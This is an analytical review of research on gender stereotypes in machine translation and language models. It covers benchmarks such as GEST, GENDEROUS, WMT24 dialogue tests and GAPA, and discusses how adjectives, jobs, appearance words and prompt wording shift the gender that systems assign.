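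A low score is hard to interpret. A model would get 0.24 if it gave stereotypical answers 24% of the time and chose "neither" otherwise, or if it never chose "neither" and split its answers 62 to 38 in favor of the stereotype. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B had the two lowest scores but the highest on another test in the set, which counts stereotypical answers to questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. Their low scores on the GEST sentences may therefore come from inconsistent answers rather than fairness.

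GenderBench's *GestCreative* test is closer to ordinary use. In each prompt, a user writing a novel requests a profile of a character whose motto is one of the GEST sentences. A program counts "he" and "she" in the reply to infer the character's gender, then compares the masculine rates for male and female stereotypes, as in the translation test. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.34.

Some of the twelve models form pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same developer:

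| Smaller model → larger model | Who said it? | Character in a novel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B → 27B | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.3 70B | 0.11 → 0.64 | 0.23 → 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B → Mistral Small 24B | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.27 → 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite → Flash | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 0.42 → 0.24 | 0.23 → 0.29 |

The larger model stereotyped more in four of the five pairs when guessing the speaker, but in only two when writing a character. So the link between size and stereotyping that was clear in the probabilities doesn't reliably appear in what chat models write.

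Models that scored high on one task tended to score low on the other, although both tasks use the same sentences. The correlation between the two scores across all twelve models is about −0.64. Part of the reason may be that the models wrote mostly female characters, the opposite of the masculine default in translation. A model that makes nearly every character a woman can't vary gender much with the motto, which limits its stereotype rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the most uneven split between male and female characters and one of the lowest stereotype rates. Flash-Lite doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the most even split but still had a fairly low stereotype rate.

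Pikuliak also had the models write characters from single trait words such as "nurturing". The stereotype rate ranged from 0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.32 for Phi-4. When a third test in GenderBench asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes, most agreed with fewer than 9% of them. A model can reject the statement that women are emotional and still make an emotional character a woman. Some of the statements are also easy to reject because they are extreme, such as one denying women equal rights.

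Scores on the GEST question range from 0.11 to 0.69, which doesn't fit Pikuliak's conclusion that LLMs from different developers behave in strikingly similar ways. The conclusion may still hold across the whole set of tests. He also writes in his documentation that the question may be too artificial for reliable testing, and few people would ask a chatbot which gender is more likely to have said something. The novel prompt is more realistic, though some of the sentences are unlikely mottos.

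The latest published run appears to be version 1.1 of GenderBench (May 2025), which has the same twelve models and scores. These models are now old. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten newer ones, including Grok 4.1 Fast, with 20 pairs of phrases written in the style of a schoolchild, and its title suggests larger differences between models than Pikuliak reported. Its test differs from GEST, because three of the pairs state the writer's gender as a control and the other 17 mix traits, such as caring and tough, with toys, colours, films and sports.

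Pikuliak and colleagues tried ChatGPT as a translator in September 2023 but found it too erratic for the smaller Slavic languages, so their translation results don't include a chat model.

### A European list of stereotypes

Pikuliak and colleagues describe their stereotypes as Western beliefs about how men and women are or should be. One of their main sources was a study of attitudes in European Union countries. They advise reviewing the list before using it for other cultures, so they left out Hindi and Marathi, although the grammar of both languages would partly suit the test.

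Even for Europe and the United States, the GEST list may describe older beliefs better than current ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) cites classic studies from around 1970 that found people considered men competent and rational and women warm and expressive. GEST includes "men are rational" and "men are professional", but the Americans whom Hentschel and colleagues surveyed saw no reliable difference in competence between men and women. A model that puts "I wanted to see more data" in the masculine may have picked up a stereotype that many people no longer hold, or the GEST sentences may measure something other than competence. Nobody has asked a sample of ordinary speakers to rate these sentences, so it isn't possible to say which explanation is right.

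EuroGEST translates the sentences into 30 languages and finds that models make similar associations across them, including in Irish and Turkish. This agreement does not show that Irish and Turkish speakers make those associations. Because EuroGEST tests only the original sixteen stereotypes, its results cannot include one that is common in Turkey but missing from that list.

Two projects have instead collected stereotypes from people in African countries. *SAFARI* (2026) contains 1,034 gender stereotypes, 58% of them about women. In *AfriStereo* (2025), the most common themes across all the social groups it covers include intelligence, strength, aggression and emotion, some of which also appear in GEST. Neither has been turned into a translation test. The language of a test can also affect its results. In *SAFARI*, Gemini 3 Pro endorsed 19% of Nigerian stereotypes about gender, ethnicity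 and other subjects when tested in English, and 31% when tested in Hausa.

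## Adjectives combined with occupations and other cues

Sentences often contain several cues about a person's gender, and these can conflict. In "the shy mechanic", the adjective fits a stereotype of women and the job fits a stereotype of men. In tests that combine the two, the job usually has more influence than the adjective, although these tests include few words about appearance.

### "Handsome" and "pretty"

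Stanovsky and colleagues tried such a combination in WinoMT, whose sentences contain a pronoun that reveals the person's gender. They put "handsome" before the job title if the person was a man and "pretty" if the person was a woman. Google Translate then got the gender right more often in three languages:

| Target language | Original sentences | With "handsome" or "pretty" |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% | 63.5% |
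| Russian | 37.7% | 48.9% |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 42.9% |

A stereotype can raise accuracy here because the system did worse with women than with men. It often failed to link "doctor" to a "her" later in the sentence and used the masculine form. Placing "pretty" right beside the noun makes a feminine translation more likely, even if the system ignores the pronoun. One stereotype offsets another, so the higher score doesn't mean that the system is less biased.

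Stanovsky and colleagues call the method impractical because someone has to know each person's gender before adding the adjective. They give figures for only three of their eight languages and don't report results for men and women separately, so it's unclear whether adding "handsome" helped.

### Twenty adjectives before German job titles

In *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Troles and Schmid (2021) tested the idea on a larger scale. They added each of 20 adjectives to the job titles in the 3,168 WinoBias sentences that make up most of WinoMT, then translated the results into German with three commercial systems in July 2020.

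The adjectives were chosen by measuring how close their word embeddings were to those of "she", "he" and longer lists of gendered words. The ten feminine adjectives include "lovely", "blonde", "bubbly" and "sassy", and the ten masculine ones include "grizzled", "wiry", "arrogant" and "affable". Both lists mix appearance with personality, and the results don't report the two separately. Embeddings reflect how writers use words, which can differ from what people believe about men and women. That may be why "affable" and "jovial" count as masculine here, although people generally ascribe more warmth to women.

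Troles and Schmid found that feminine and masculine adjectives both increased the share of feminine translations. They had expected feminine adjectives to increase it and masculine ones to reduce it. DeepL's share of feminine translations rose from 41.7% without an adjective to 44.6% with a masculine one and 49.5% with a feminine one. Google's rose from 33.2% to 37.9% and 40.1%, and Microsoft's from 35.8% to 39.3% and 42.5%.

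This looks as if "grizzled" made the systems think of women, but there is a simpler reading. Half of the sentences contain a feminine pronoun, so a system that made no mistakes would use the feminine about 50% of the time. The published counts show how often each system gave men and women the correct gender:

| System | Person | No adjective | Masculine adjective | Feminine adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
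| DeepL | Women | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| DeepL | Men | 94% | 93% | 89% |
| Microsoft | Women | 65% | 72% | 77% |
| Microsoft | Men | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Google | Women | 55% | 66% | 69% |
| Google | Men | 89% | 89% | 88% |

With a masculine adjective, the systems translated the gender of more women correctly and of hardly any more men incorrectly. They seem to have followed the pronoun better. Feminine adjectives raised accuracy for women by a further 3 to 6 points, and a stereotype can explain only this further gain. In DeepL, feminine adjectives also raised the share of men translated as women from 6% to 11%.

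Mistranslations complicate the comparison because the percentages leave out sentences in which the job title was wrong or its gender unclear. For Microsoft, these made up 19% of the sentences with masculine adjectives but 6% of those without an adjective. As a share of all sentences, Microsoft's feminine translations fell from 33% without an adjective to 31% with a masculine one. DeepL's still rose, from 40% to 43%, and Google's rose by about one point.

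Troles and Schmid conclude that Stanovsky and colleagues could probably have put either "handsome" or "pretty" in every sentence and still improved the score. They didn't test those two words, but by their counts, adding masculine adjectives to every sentence raised Google's overall accuracy from 72% to 78%, which supports the general point. They can't explain why any adjective should help. They warn that the effect could itself be a bias, if merely describing a person makes a system more likely to treat that person as a woman.

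The researchers also wrote sentences with no pronoun, such as "The baker dances in the club", using 42 verbs and 99 jobs. DeepL used the feminine in 11.9% of the sentences with stereotypically feminine verbs such as "giggle" and "crochet", and in 6.6% of those with stereotypically masculine verbs such as "brawl" and "gamble". The difference was smaller for Microsoft and not statistically significant for Google. When the job was neutral or masculine, all three systems used the feminine less than 2% of the time, even with a feminine verb.

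### "Good" and "bad" in Hungarian

Farkas and Németh found a shift in the opposite direction. They added "good", "very good", "bad" and "very bad" to their Hungarian sentences about 742 jobs, as in *ő egy jó orvos* ("he/she is a good doctor"), and checked whether Google Translate changed the English pronoun.

| Added words | Pronouns that changed | "She" in the translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21% |
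| Good | 5% | 16% |
| Very good | 7% | 14% |
| Bad | 11% | 10% |
| Very bad | 12% | 9% |

With one exception, every change was from "she" to "he". The adjectives changed the pronoun for 5% to 12% of the jobs, but only 21% had "she" to begin with. Adding "good" removed about a quarter of the "she"s, and adding "very bad" removed more than half.

Farkas and Németh conclude that the job influences the pronoun more than the adjective does. Their test supports this only for general praise and criticism. "Good" and "bad" aren't strongly associated with either gender, so the result doesn't show how "pretty" or "gentle" would affect the pronoun with the same 742 jobs.

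### Why the two results differ

The direction of translation is one possible explanation, since a system translating into German has to choose a form of the job title, while one translating into English has to choose a pronoun. It may matter more that the English sentences contained "he" or "she", so an adjective could improve accuracy by helping the system use that clue. The Hungarian sentences contained no gender clue, so an extra word could only strengthen or weaken the association between the job and a gender. Farkas and Németh suggest that more complex sentences favour the masculine, but say that this needs further proof. The Turkish results of Ciora and colleagues, which also came from sentences without a gender clue, fit this suggestion.

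The choice of adjectives explains less. Troles and Schmid picked adjectives for their gender associations, and Farkas and Németh did not. This could explain the size of the shifts but not their direction, because even the masculine adjectives increased the feminine share in German.

A later test, which translated English text without pronouns, provides a partial check. Eight of its 15 adjectives made a masculine translation less likely and seven made it more likely, though most of these effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Translating from English therefore does not by itself make every adjective favour the feminine. The explanation based on clues is still an inference, because nobody has tested the same adjectives in both directions, with and without a pronoun.

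### Thirty jobs and fifteen adjectives

In that later test, *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner and colleagues removed every grammatical clue to gender. They used US labour statistics to choose ten jobs held mostly by women, ten held mostly by men and ten that were relatively balanced. They combined each job with 15 adjectives. An earlier study of word embeddings had found that five of these were associated with women, five with men and five with neither. This gave 450 sentences such as "The clever assistant finished the work", plus 30 without an adjective. They tested translation into Greek, as Gkovedarou and colleagues had in their earlier study, and into German, Spanish and Dutch.

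The researchers ran the sentences through DeepL, Google Translate and two LLMs, GPT-4o and EuroLLM 9B, in early 2025. They labelled the gender of every translation by hand. GPT-4o used the masculine most often, in an average of 77% of sentences across Greek, German and Spanish, compared with 71% for Google, 70% for DeepL and 66% for EuroLLM. EuroLLM's lower figure comes partly from its many errors. In Dutch, 60% to 75% of the translations were neutral, because most Dutch job titles apply equally to men and women.

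Jobs held mostly by men and balanced jobs came out masculine 87% to 93% of the time, whichever type of adjective preceded them. Most of the rest were errors. The adjective made a visible difference only for jobs held mostly by women:

| Feminine translations of female-dominated jobs | Feminine adjective | Neutral adjective | Masculine adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 56% | 47% | 35% |
| German | 61% | 51% | 40% |
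| Spanish | 54% | 42% | 32% |
| Dutch | 38% | 33% | 27% |

Part of this pattern comes from mistranslations of "stable", one of the five masculine adjectives. It was often translated as the noun for a building where horses are kept, so that a Greek translation had "the dietitian of the stable" finishing the work. Such errors lower the feminine share in the last column but aren't evidence about gender. If every "stable" sentence were an error, leaving them out would raise the last column to about 44% in Greek, 50% in German and 40% in Spanish, close to the figures for neutral adjectives. These errors don't affect the gap between feminine and neutral adjectives.

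The researchers also estimated each adjective's effect on the odds of a masculine translation, using only the ten female-dominated jobs and leaving out Dutch. "Pleasant" multiplied the odds by 0.28 and "shy" by 0.48. If a job came out masculine 60% of the time without an adjective, adding "pleasant" would reduce that to about 30%, and adding "shy" to about 42%. "Stable" had the lowest value, 0.21, probably because so many of its translations were errors and therefore not masculine.

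None of the other 12 adjectives, including "strong", "clever" and "gentle", had a statistically significant effect. "Strong" multiplied the odds by 1.4, but plausible values ranged from 0.7 to 2.9. The result for "shy" is borderline, and among 15 adjectives one borderline result could easily arise by chance. Each adjective had only 120 translations, across ten jobs, three languages and four systems.

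The job made a much bigger difference. In German, the odds of a masculine translation were about 0.02 times as high for "receptionist" as for "assistant". "Assistant" had the lowest share of women among the ten jobs, at 85%, which might explain why it so often became masculine. But "hairdresser" became masculine just as often, although 92% of hairdressers are women.

Hackenbuchner and colleagues conclude that a noun's stereotype predicts gender better than an adjective's. Their test provides little evidence about appearance, because only one of its 15 adjectives, "strong", could plausibly describe someone's looks. Rescigno and colleagues found that "beautiful" had a strong effect, so a word such as "pretty" might have changed the gender assigned even to male-dominated jobs.

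### Asking for every gender

The same researchers tried a simple remedy on the 30 sentences without adjectives. They asked the two LLMs for all possible gender alternatives instead of requesting a translation. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.4 versions per sentence in Greek, 2.6 in Spanish, 2.7 in Dutch and 3.8 in German. Masculine and feminine versions were about equally common in Greek (47% and 50%), German (29% each) and Spanish (43% and 39%).

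GPT-4o also produced some neutral wordings, such as the German *Elektrofachkraft* ("electrical specialist") for "electrician". These made up 16% of its German versions but only about 1% of its Greek ones. Its methods varied from sentence to sentence, and some of the alternatives reworded "finished the work" instead of changing the person's gender. EuroLLM's responses praised the user's awareness of gender in translation but contained few usable translations.

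The even split shows that GPT-4o can produce the feminine forms when asked. But a list with one version for each gender is balanced by design, so the split isn't evidence that the model's associations changed. People who don't ask would still get the mostly masculine default.

The researchers also tried a less direct hint, rewriting the 30 sentences with "their", as in "The assistant finished their work". "Their" can refer to a non-binary person or someone whose gender is unknown, but the systems still produced almost no neutral translations in Greek, German and Spanish. DeepL and Google sometimes treated "their" as plural, for example by translating a single firefighter as several.

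### Speakers and manners of speaking

In a story, the clue that affects an adjective's translation may be in another sentence. *WMT24 Test Suite* (Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo, 2024) tested this with short passages of dialogue. The systems in the 2024 WMT competition translated the passages into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. The adjectives were inside the quotation marks and the other clues were outside.

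One set of passages varied only the manner of speaking. A first-person speaker says "I think I'm courageous", and the narration adds nothing, a stereotypically masculine adverb such as "suavely", or a stereotypically feminine one such as "gently". The speaker's gender is unknown in every version. These are the shares of feminine adjectives in Czech for three of the systems:

| System | Masculine adverb | No adverb | Feminine adverb |
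|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-MH | 38% | 70% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 19% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 6% | 12% |

The masculine and feminine adverbs produced results more than ten points apart in 28 of the 50 combinations of system and language. The effect was most common in Czech and least common in Spanish. There were only three adverbs of each kind, so one unusual word could strongly affect the result.

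Another set introduced two characters, such as a "prudish secretary" and a "grizzled judge". One character then described themselves or the other. When the text left the gender open, Claude 3.5 never used a feminine adjective in Spanish for the stereotypically male characters, but did so 39% of the time for the stereotypically female ones. For GPT-4, the figures were 0% and 27%.

The descriptions could also override a pronoun. If the secretary is "he", any adjective he uses about himself should be masculine. GPT-4's Spanish adjectives were correct 99% of the time when the character's gender matched the stereotype and 53% when it didn't. Claude 3.5 fell from 100% to 74%. About half of the systems had similar trouble, while several others, including some online translation services, stayed above 95% in both cases.

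Dawkins and colleagues used regression to compare the influence of each clue while holding the others constant. They included three properties of the adjective in the dialogue: its gender stereotype, its valence, and whether it described looks or character. The character description had the largest effect in eight of the nine published analyses. The manner of speaking was less dominant. Its effect was about as strong as the effects of the adjective's properties, or somewhat stronger. These analyses cover the systems that reacted most to the clue in question, so the effects would be smaller for a typical system.

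The comparison also favours the character descriptions because each one pairs a stereotyped adjective with a matching job, as in "pretty nurse" or "strong doctor", giving two gender cues instead of one. The job may cause most of the effect, since *GENDEROUS* found that jobs had much more influence than adjectives. The test has no passages about a "strong nurse" or a "pretty doctor", which would help separate the two effects.

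Dawkins and colleagues used the same labels for valence and for looks or character that Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues used in Icelandic. In the passages with adverbs, words for looks led to significantly more feminine forms than words for character in five of nine analyses, and never to significantly fewer. Valence had no consistent effect. In the passages with characters, negative adjectives tended toward feminine forms in all three Icelandic analyses but toward masculine forms in five of the six Spanish and Czech ones. The published analyses estimate one effect of valence for looks and character together, so they can't show whether the crossed pattern that Sólmundsdóttir and colleagues found also appears here. Dawkins and colleagues released their labels and results, so other researchers could check.

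Even without stereotypes, the gender a system chooses for one speaker in a conversation can depend on the gender of the other. When one speaker's gender was unknown, Claude 3.5 used feminine Spanish adjectives for that person 42% of the time if the other speaker was a man and 7% if the other was a woman, as if conversations normally took place between a man and a woman. Another system, IKUN, used them 26% of the time with a man and 73% with a woman. To measure the effect of "clever" in a dialogue, testers therefore also have to keep the other speaker's gender constant.

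### Clues in natural sentences

All of these sentences come from templates. For *You Shall Know a Word's Gender by the Company it Keeps*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and colleagues (2024) collected 892 real English sentences that mention a person without revealing their gender. DeepL translated 75% of them into German with a masculine noun and 6.6% with a feminine one. The researchers then picked 60 sentences with a more even mix and asked 22 people which gender, if any, they associated with the person.

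They also tested the nouns alone. Putting a noun in its sentence changed DeepL's choice of gender in 17% of cases and the average person's in 44%. The gap is partly because people could also answer "non-binary" or give no gender, and DeepL could not. The 17% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary text, since the researchers selected sentences that DeepL didn't always make masculine.

DeepL and the annotators sometimes assigned opposite genders to the same person. In a headline about a massage therapist jailed for sexually assaulting clients, DeepL translated the therapist as a woman, while the annotators thought of a man. When a therapist discussed how often a client should go on dates, DeepL translated the therapist as a man, while the annotators thought of a woman. In the headline, the word "massage" may have influenced DeepL and the crime may have influenced the annotators, but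 the translations alone can't confirm that.

### Scoring each word's influence

*What Triggers my Model?* (Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems, 2025) examines which words influence a translation model's output. The study again looks at translation from English into German, using 60 natural sentences and OPUS-MT, an open model whose internal calculations researchers can inspect.

For each sentence, they took the model's translation and wrote a second version with the opposite gender. For example, if the model had written *der Berater* (a male adviser), the alternative was *die Beraterin*. They then found the first place where the versions differ, here *der* and *die*, and calculated how much each English word contributed to the model producing one rather than the other. Everything before that point is the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates the choice of gender.

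The researchers scaled the scores in each sentence to add up to 1, then removed punctuation, articles and the noun for the person to study the context. In a sentence about a scotch maker and a consumer, where the consumer's gender was in question, the highest remaining scores were 0.079 (about 8% of the total) for "scotch", 0.075 for "maker" and 0.052 for "engage".

There is no agreed score above which a word counts as influential. The researchers tried four rules: selecting a fixed percentage of the words, only the top word, every word above a certain score, or the smallest group of words that made up a given share of the remaining total. They compared the selected words with those that 20 people had marked as affecting their impression of the person's gender. The last rule gave the closest match. With the share set at 20%, people had marked 83% of the words it selected.

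The 83% overlap probably exaggerates the similarity. A word counted as a match if one of the 20 people had marked it, and the overlap fell to 68% when at least two people had to mark it. The researchers don't report how many matches randomly chosen words would produce. That number may be high, because extending the selection to words that made up half of the total score only reduced the overlap to 75%.

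A match also means only that a word influenced both the model and a person, even if it suggested different genders to them. OPUS-MT translated 88% of the people in these sentences as masculine, while most annotators thought of a woman in a third of the sentences. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew many random translations of an ambiguous sentence about a mechanic, their OPUS-MT models produced only masculine nouns. With such a strong masculine default, a word can have the highest score in its sentence and still be far from changing the translation.

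Nouns made up 31% of the words that influenced the model and verbs 29%, with adjectives well behind. Adjectives ranked second, after names, among the words that people marked. The model relied mostly on words with a close grammatical link to the person, while people used clues from further away. Adjectives may therefore matter less to this model than to a human reader, although the result also depends on how many adjectives the sentences contained.

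Hackenbuchner and colleagues don't claim that their scores faithfully explain how the model works. Replacing a high-scoring word and checking whether the gender changes, as the template studies do with adjectives, would be a more direct test.

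## Appearance and gender in language models

The largest study of appearance words without job titles starts from the question of how software should describe people in photographs to readers who can't see them. A common approach is to name visible features, such as hair and clothing, and leave out gender, but many of these features themselves suggest a gender to both people and language models.

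### The advice to name visible features

Many blind people use screen readers, programs that read aloud the text of web pages and the written descriptions attached to images, called alt text. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares how Facebook and two museums write these descriptions. Facebook's automatic system mentioned beards and jewelry but never stated a person's gender, because its developers thought gender too personal and complex to read from a photo. In 2020, Google's image recognition service replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person". The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* likewise suggests writing "person" and describing hair, clothing or expression if they matter.

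For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. All but one preferred concrete visual details to identity labels when the writer of an image description can't confirm someone's identity. However, two participants thought that sighted writers who make an assumption about someone's identity should share it with blind readers, and a few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly.

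*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) argues that the advice to describe a person's features when their gender is unknown rests on an untested assumption that such descriptions are neutral. Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York, gives its writers this advice but notes that these features "inadvertently tend to indicate masculine or feminine characteristics". Hanley and colleagues see an advantage in this, because blind readers can then draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do. They also warn that a short description gives each detail too much weight. If the alt text mentions only a person and red nail polish, the reader may take the polish as a statement of gender.

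### How people rated 316 descriptions

Wan and colleagues collected 316 descriptions of physical features in a dataset called GAPA (Gender Associations of Physical Attributes). The LLMs GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 wrote 170 of them, such as "an hourglass figure". Another 96 came from six popular novels, including *Twilight* and *The Lord of the Rings*. People wrote the other 50 after looking at pictures of faces. They said which gender they associated with each face and listed the features behind their answer.

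The researchers then asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given feature. Each person rated a given description for only one gender, so nobody directly compared "a woman with broad shoulders" with "a man with broad shoulders". They gave 14,706 ratings, about 16 for each combination of description and gender.

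GAPA has two measures. Gender association is the average rating of a description for one gender. Gender distinctiveness is the gap between the highest and second-highest of the three averages. These invented ratings show how they differ:

| Description | Woman | Man | Non-binary person | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| B | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| C | 5.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.1 |

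Description A is strongly associated with all three genders, so it is little help in identifying a person's gender. B is a fairly unusual description for anyone, but it clearly indicates a man. C almost rules out a man, yet its distinctiveness is as low as A's, which shows a weakness of the second measure.

In the real ratings, 53% of the 316 descriptions (about 167) had a significantly stronger association with one gender than with the others. Chance alone would produce about 16 at the usual 5% threshold. The remaining 47% aren't necessarily neutral, because each average comes from only about 16 ratings, and two averages would have to differ by roughly a point to count as significantly different.

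In most of the clear cases, the average rating for non-binary people fell between those for women and men. About 70% of descriptions with this pattern showed a significant difference. Descriptions whose average was highest for non-binary people were the least common and seldom showed a significant difference.

The correlation between a description's ratings for men and for women was only −0.16 overall, which suggests that people don't see masculine and feminine looks as simple opposites. It was −0.61 for descriptions written by people looking at faces and +0.27 for those from novels. The way Wan and colleagues collected the descriptions probably explains much of this gap. The people looking at faces were listing their reasons for choosing a gender, so they picked features that separate women from men. Novels contain some phrases that would sound odd about anyone and others that would suit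 anyone, which pushes the ratings for men and women up or down together.

A different mix of sources could therefore raise or lower the 53% figure. The list also combines several kinds of gender cue. Men have beards more often than women, but a phrase like "delicate hands" may reflect the writer's attitude more than the person's appearance. The raters judged how likely people are to say something, which depends on both facts about bodies and stereotypes. GAPA doesn't separate flattering from unflattering descriptions, so it can't test the Icelandic finding about looks.

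Raters started from a gender and judged the feature, while a blind reader of alt text starts from the feature and may infer a gender. The ratings show that many descriptions could support such an inference, but not how often readers make it or how they combine several features. For example, Hanley and colleagues suggest that "long hair" may give a different impression when the person is also holding a guitar.

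### How sixteen models compared

Wan and colleagues put the same question to 16 LLMs and correlated their answers with the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's scores rose and fell exactly with people's. Averaged over the three genders, the correlations ranged from 0.17 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. Commercial models had only a small advantage, as Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, averaged 0.65.

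Two human baselines help to interpret these figures. The first is the correlation between one rater's answers and the average of everyone else's, which shows how well a typical person would do. The second is the highest score that a perfect model could expect, given that the human averages contain some noise. It is the square root of the reliability of those averages:

reliability = *V* / (*V* + *N*/*k*)

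Here *V* is the true variance between descriptions, *N* is the variance due to disagreement between raters, and *k* is the number of raters. Suppose *V* is 1, *N* is 4 and *k* is 16. The reliability is then 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so a perfect model would score about 0.89. A typical rater would score about 0.40, because one person's quirks are not averaged out. A model can therefore beat the typical rater and still be far from capturing what people think on average.

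Several models reached or passed the typical rater for women and non-binary people. Wan and colleagues conclude that models match human judgments least well for men. That may be true in comparison with the human baselines, but it isn't true of the correlations themselves in the nine models whose results they break down by gender. All nine had their lowest correlation for non-binary people, as in these four examples:

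| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-trained | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Human raters also agreed least with one another about non-binary people, which lowers the maximum score a model could reach for that group. Scores are lowest for men only after adjusting for this.

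The models' scores bunched between 3 and 5, while people used the whole scale. Wan and colleagues interpret this as caution. A model asked for one number may instead give something like an average opinion, and averages of human ratings would also lie closer to the middle than individual ratings do. After instruction training, the open models used the scale more as people do, and their scores were closer to the human ones in absolute terms. But the correlations didn't consistently improve, so the models weren't much better at telling which features go with which gender.

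Some models declined to answer, far more often when the question was about a non-binary person. One model replied that non-binary people can have any eye shape, like anyone else. This is sensible, but it applies equally to women and men. The refusals came almost entirely from Gemini 3 Flash and the instruction-trained open models, while the versions without that training hardly ever refused. This suggests that the training taught the models to treat questions about non-binary people as sensitive. Some models objected by giving the lowest rating, 1, which looks the same as a judgment that the feature is very unlikely.

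### Whether a model should match people

Wan and colleagues call the differences between models and people distortions, which implies that a model should match the human ratings. Whether a model should match them depends on its purpose. An editor who wants to know whether a description will suggest a gender to readers needs a model with the same associations as those readers. The same associations are a fault in a translation system that turns "I have delicate hands" into a sentence about a woman. Ideally, a system would represent the association but not use it to choose a gender when the text leaves the gender open.

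A high correlation also doesn't show whether a model's associations are as strong as people's. If a model doubled every difference in the human ratings, its correlation would stay the same. The bunched scores suggest that these models understate the differences when they give ratings, but a model that rates a feature only slightly higher for women could still write "she" every time it describes someone with that feature.

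Training on more data may make models better at their tasks and also make their judgments more like people's prejudices. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) reports both effects in models that match images with text. Larger datasets had the largest effect on judgments that no photo can support, such as how trustworthy a person is.

Hafner et al. (2025) point out that correcting the link between "he" or "she" and occupations may leave a model's response to other cues unchanged. They also warn that training on fixed categories of men and women can reduce gender to a narrow set of physical attributes. Training a model to reproduce GAPA's averages would carry that risk, because the averages do not show how much the raters disagreed.

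### Small changes to the question

GAPA's question names a gender, and this alone may affect the answers. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, gave six open models descriptions such as "There is a person with long hair" and measured the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" in what came next. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction, such as "Complete the following description", or only the sentence to continue.

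To compare two versions of a prompt, they added up the changes in the three pronouns' shares and halved the total:

*D* = ½ (|Δhe| + |Δshe| + |Δthey|)

If the shares for "he", "she" and "they" change from 60%, 20% and 20% to 40%, 15% and 45%, then *D* = ½ (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.25. This means a quarter of the probability has moved to a different pronoun.

Most models averaged about 0.5 across both kinds of change. Mentioning gender had a larger effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where mentioning gender had little effect. Gao and Kreiss interpret a score of 0.5 as a change of pronoun in about half of the cases, but the formula doesn't measure this. If the probability of "he" fell from 100% to 50% and the other two pronouns rose to 25% each, the score would be 0.5, but "he" would still be the most likely pronoun.

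In all six models, prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias produced more "they" and less "he". Bias tests and discussions of them are common online, so the models may have learned that neutral language is typical in these contexts. Gao and Kreiss say that this would be enough to explain their results, and they don't claim that the models know they are being tested.

Some of the changes also altered the task. One prompt asks for the first "word" that comes to mind, and its counterpart asks for the first "gendered pronoun". In the published multiple-choice prompts, the version without gender offers "he" and "she", while the version with gender offers "he" and "they". If the researchers used those options throughout, some of the increase in "they" comes from the change in options. The other tasks don't have this problem, but the average across tasks includes the multiple-choice results.

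Counting the pronouns that models chose gave larger shifts than measuring probabilities, because of the same cut-off that distorts comparisons in translation.

Gao and Kreiss also repeated two older tests with slightly different wording. One test asks questions such as whether women or men prefer to study a subject, and they put "Gender Bias Test:" before each question. On one set of questions, this lowered the bias score of the model Flan-T5-XL from 0.85 to 0.24, and that of the smaller Flan-T5-Large from 0.42 to −0.10, a slight bias in the opposite direction. The models themselves had not changed, so a score from one wording is weak evidence of how biased a model is.

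In German, the gender a model gives a character can depend on which word for "person" the prompt uses. *Die Person* is grammatically feminine and *der Mensch* ("the human being") is masculine, but both can refer to anyone. Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to describe a fictional *Person* or *Mensch*. With GPT-4o mini, the character's gender matched the noun's 80% of the time. With Claude 3 Haiku, it matched only 53% of the time, because 93% of all the model's characters were women.

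### The words models choose for men and women

The tests so far give a model a feature and check which gender it associates with that feature. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) did the reverse in *Marked Personas*, asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 2,700 short descriptions of people. The prompts covered five ethnic groups and three genders, with wording such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself."

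They then looked for the words that set each group's descriptions apart. For each word, their method compares the odds of finding it in two sets of texts, such as those about women and those about men, and adjusts for how common the word is overall. It keeps only differences that chance would rarely produce. These are some of the words it found:

| Person described | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
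| Man | beard, jawline, build, broad, muscular, tall, short, trimmed, jeans |
| Woman | beautiful, beauty, grace, delicate, petite, figure, curves, long, jewelry |
| Non-binary person | androgynous, gender, identity, norms, expectations, pronouns |

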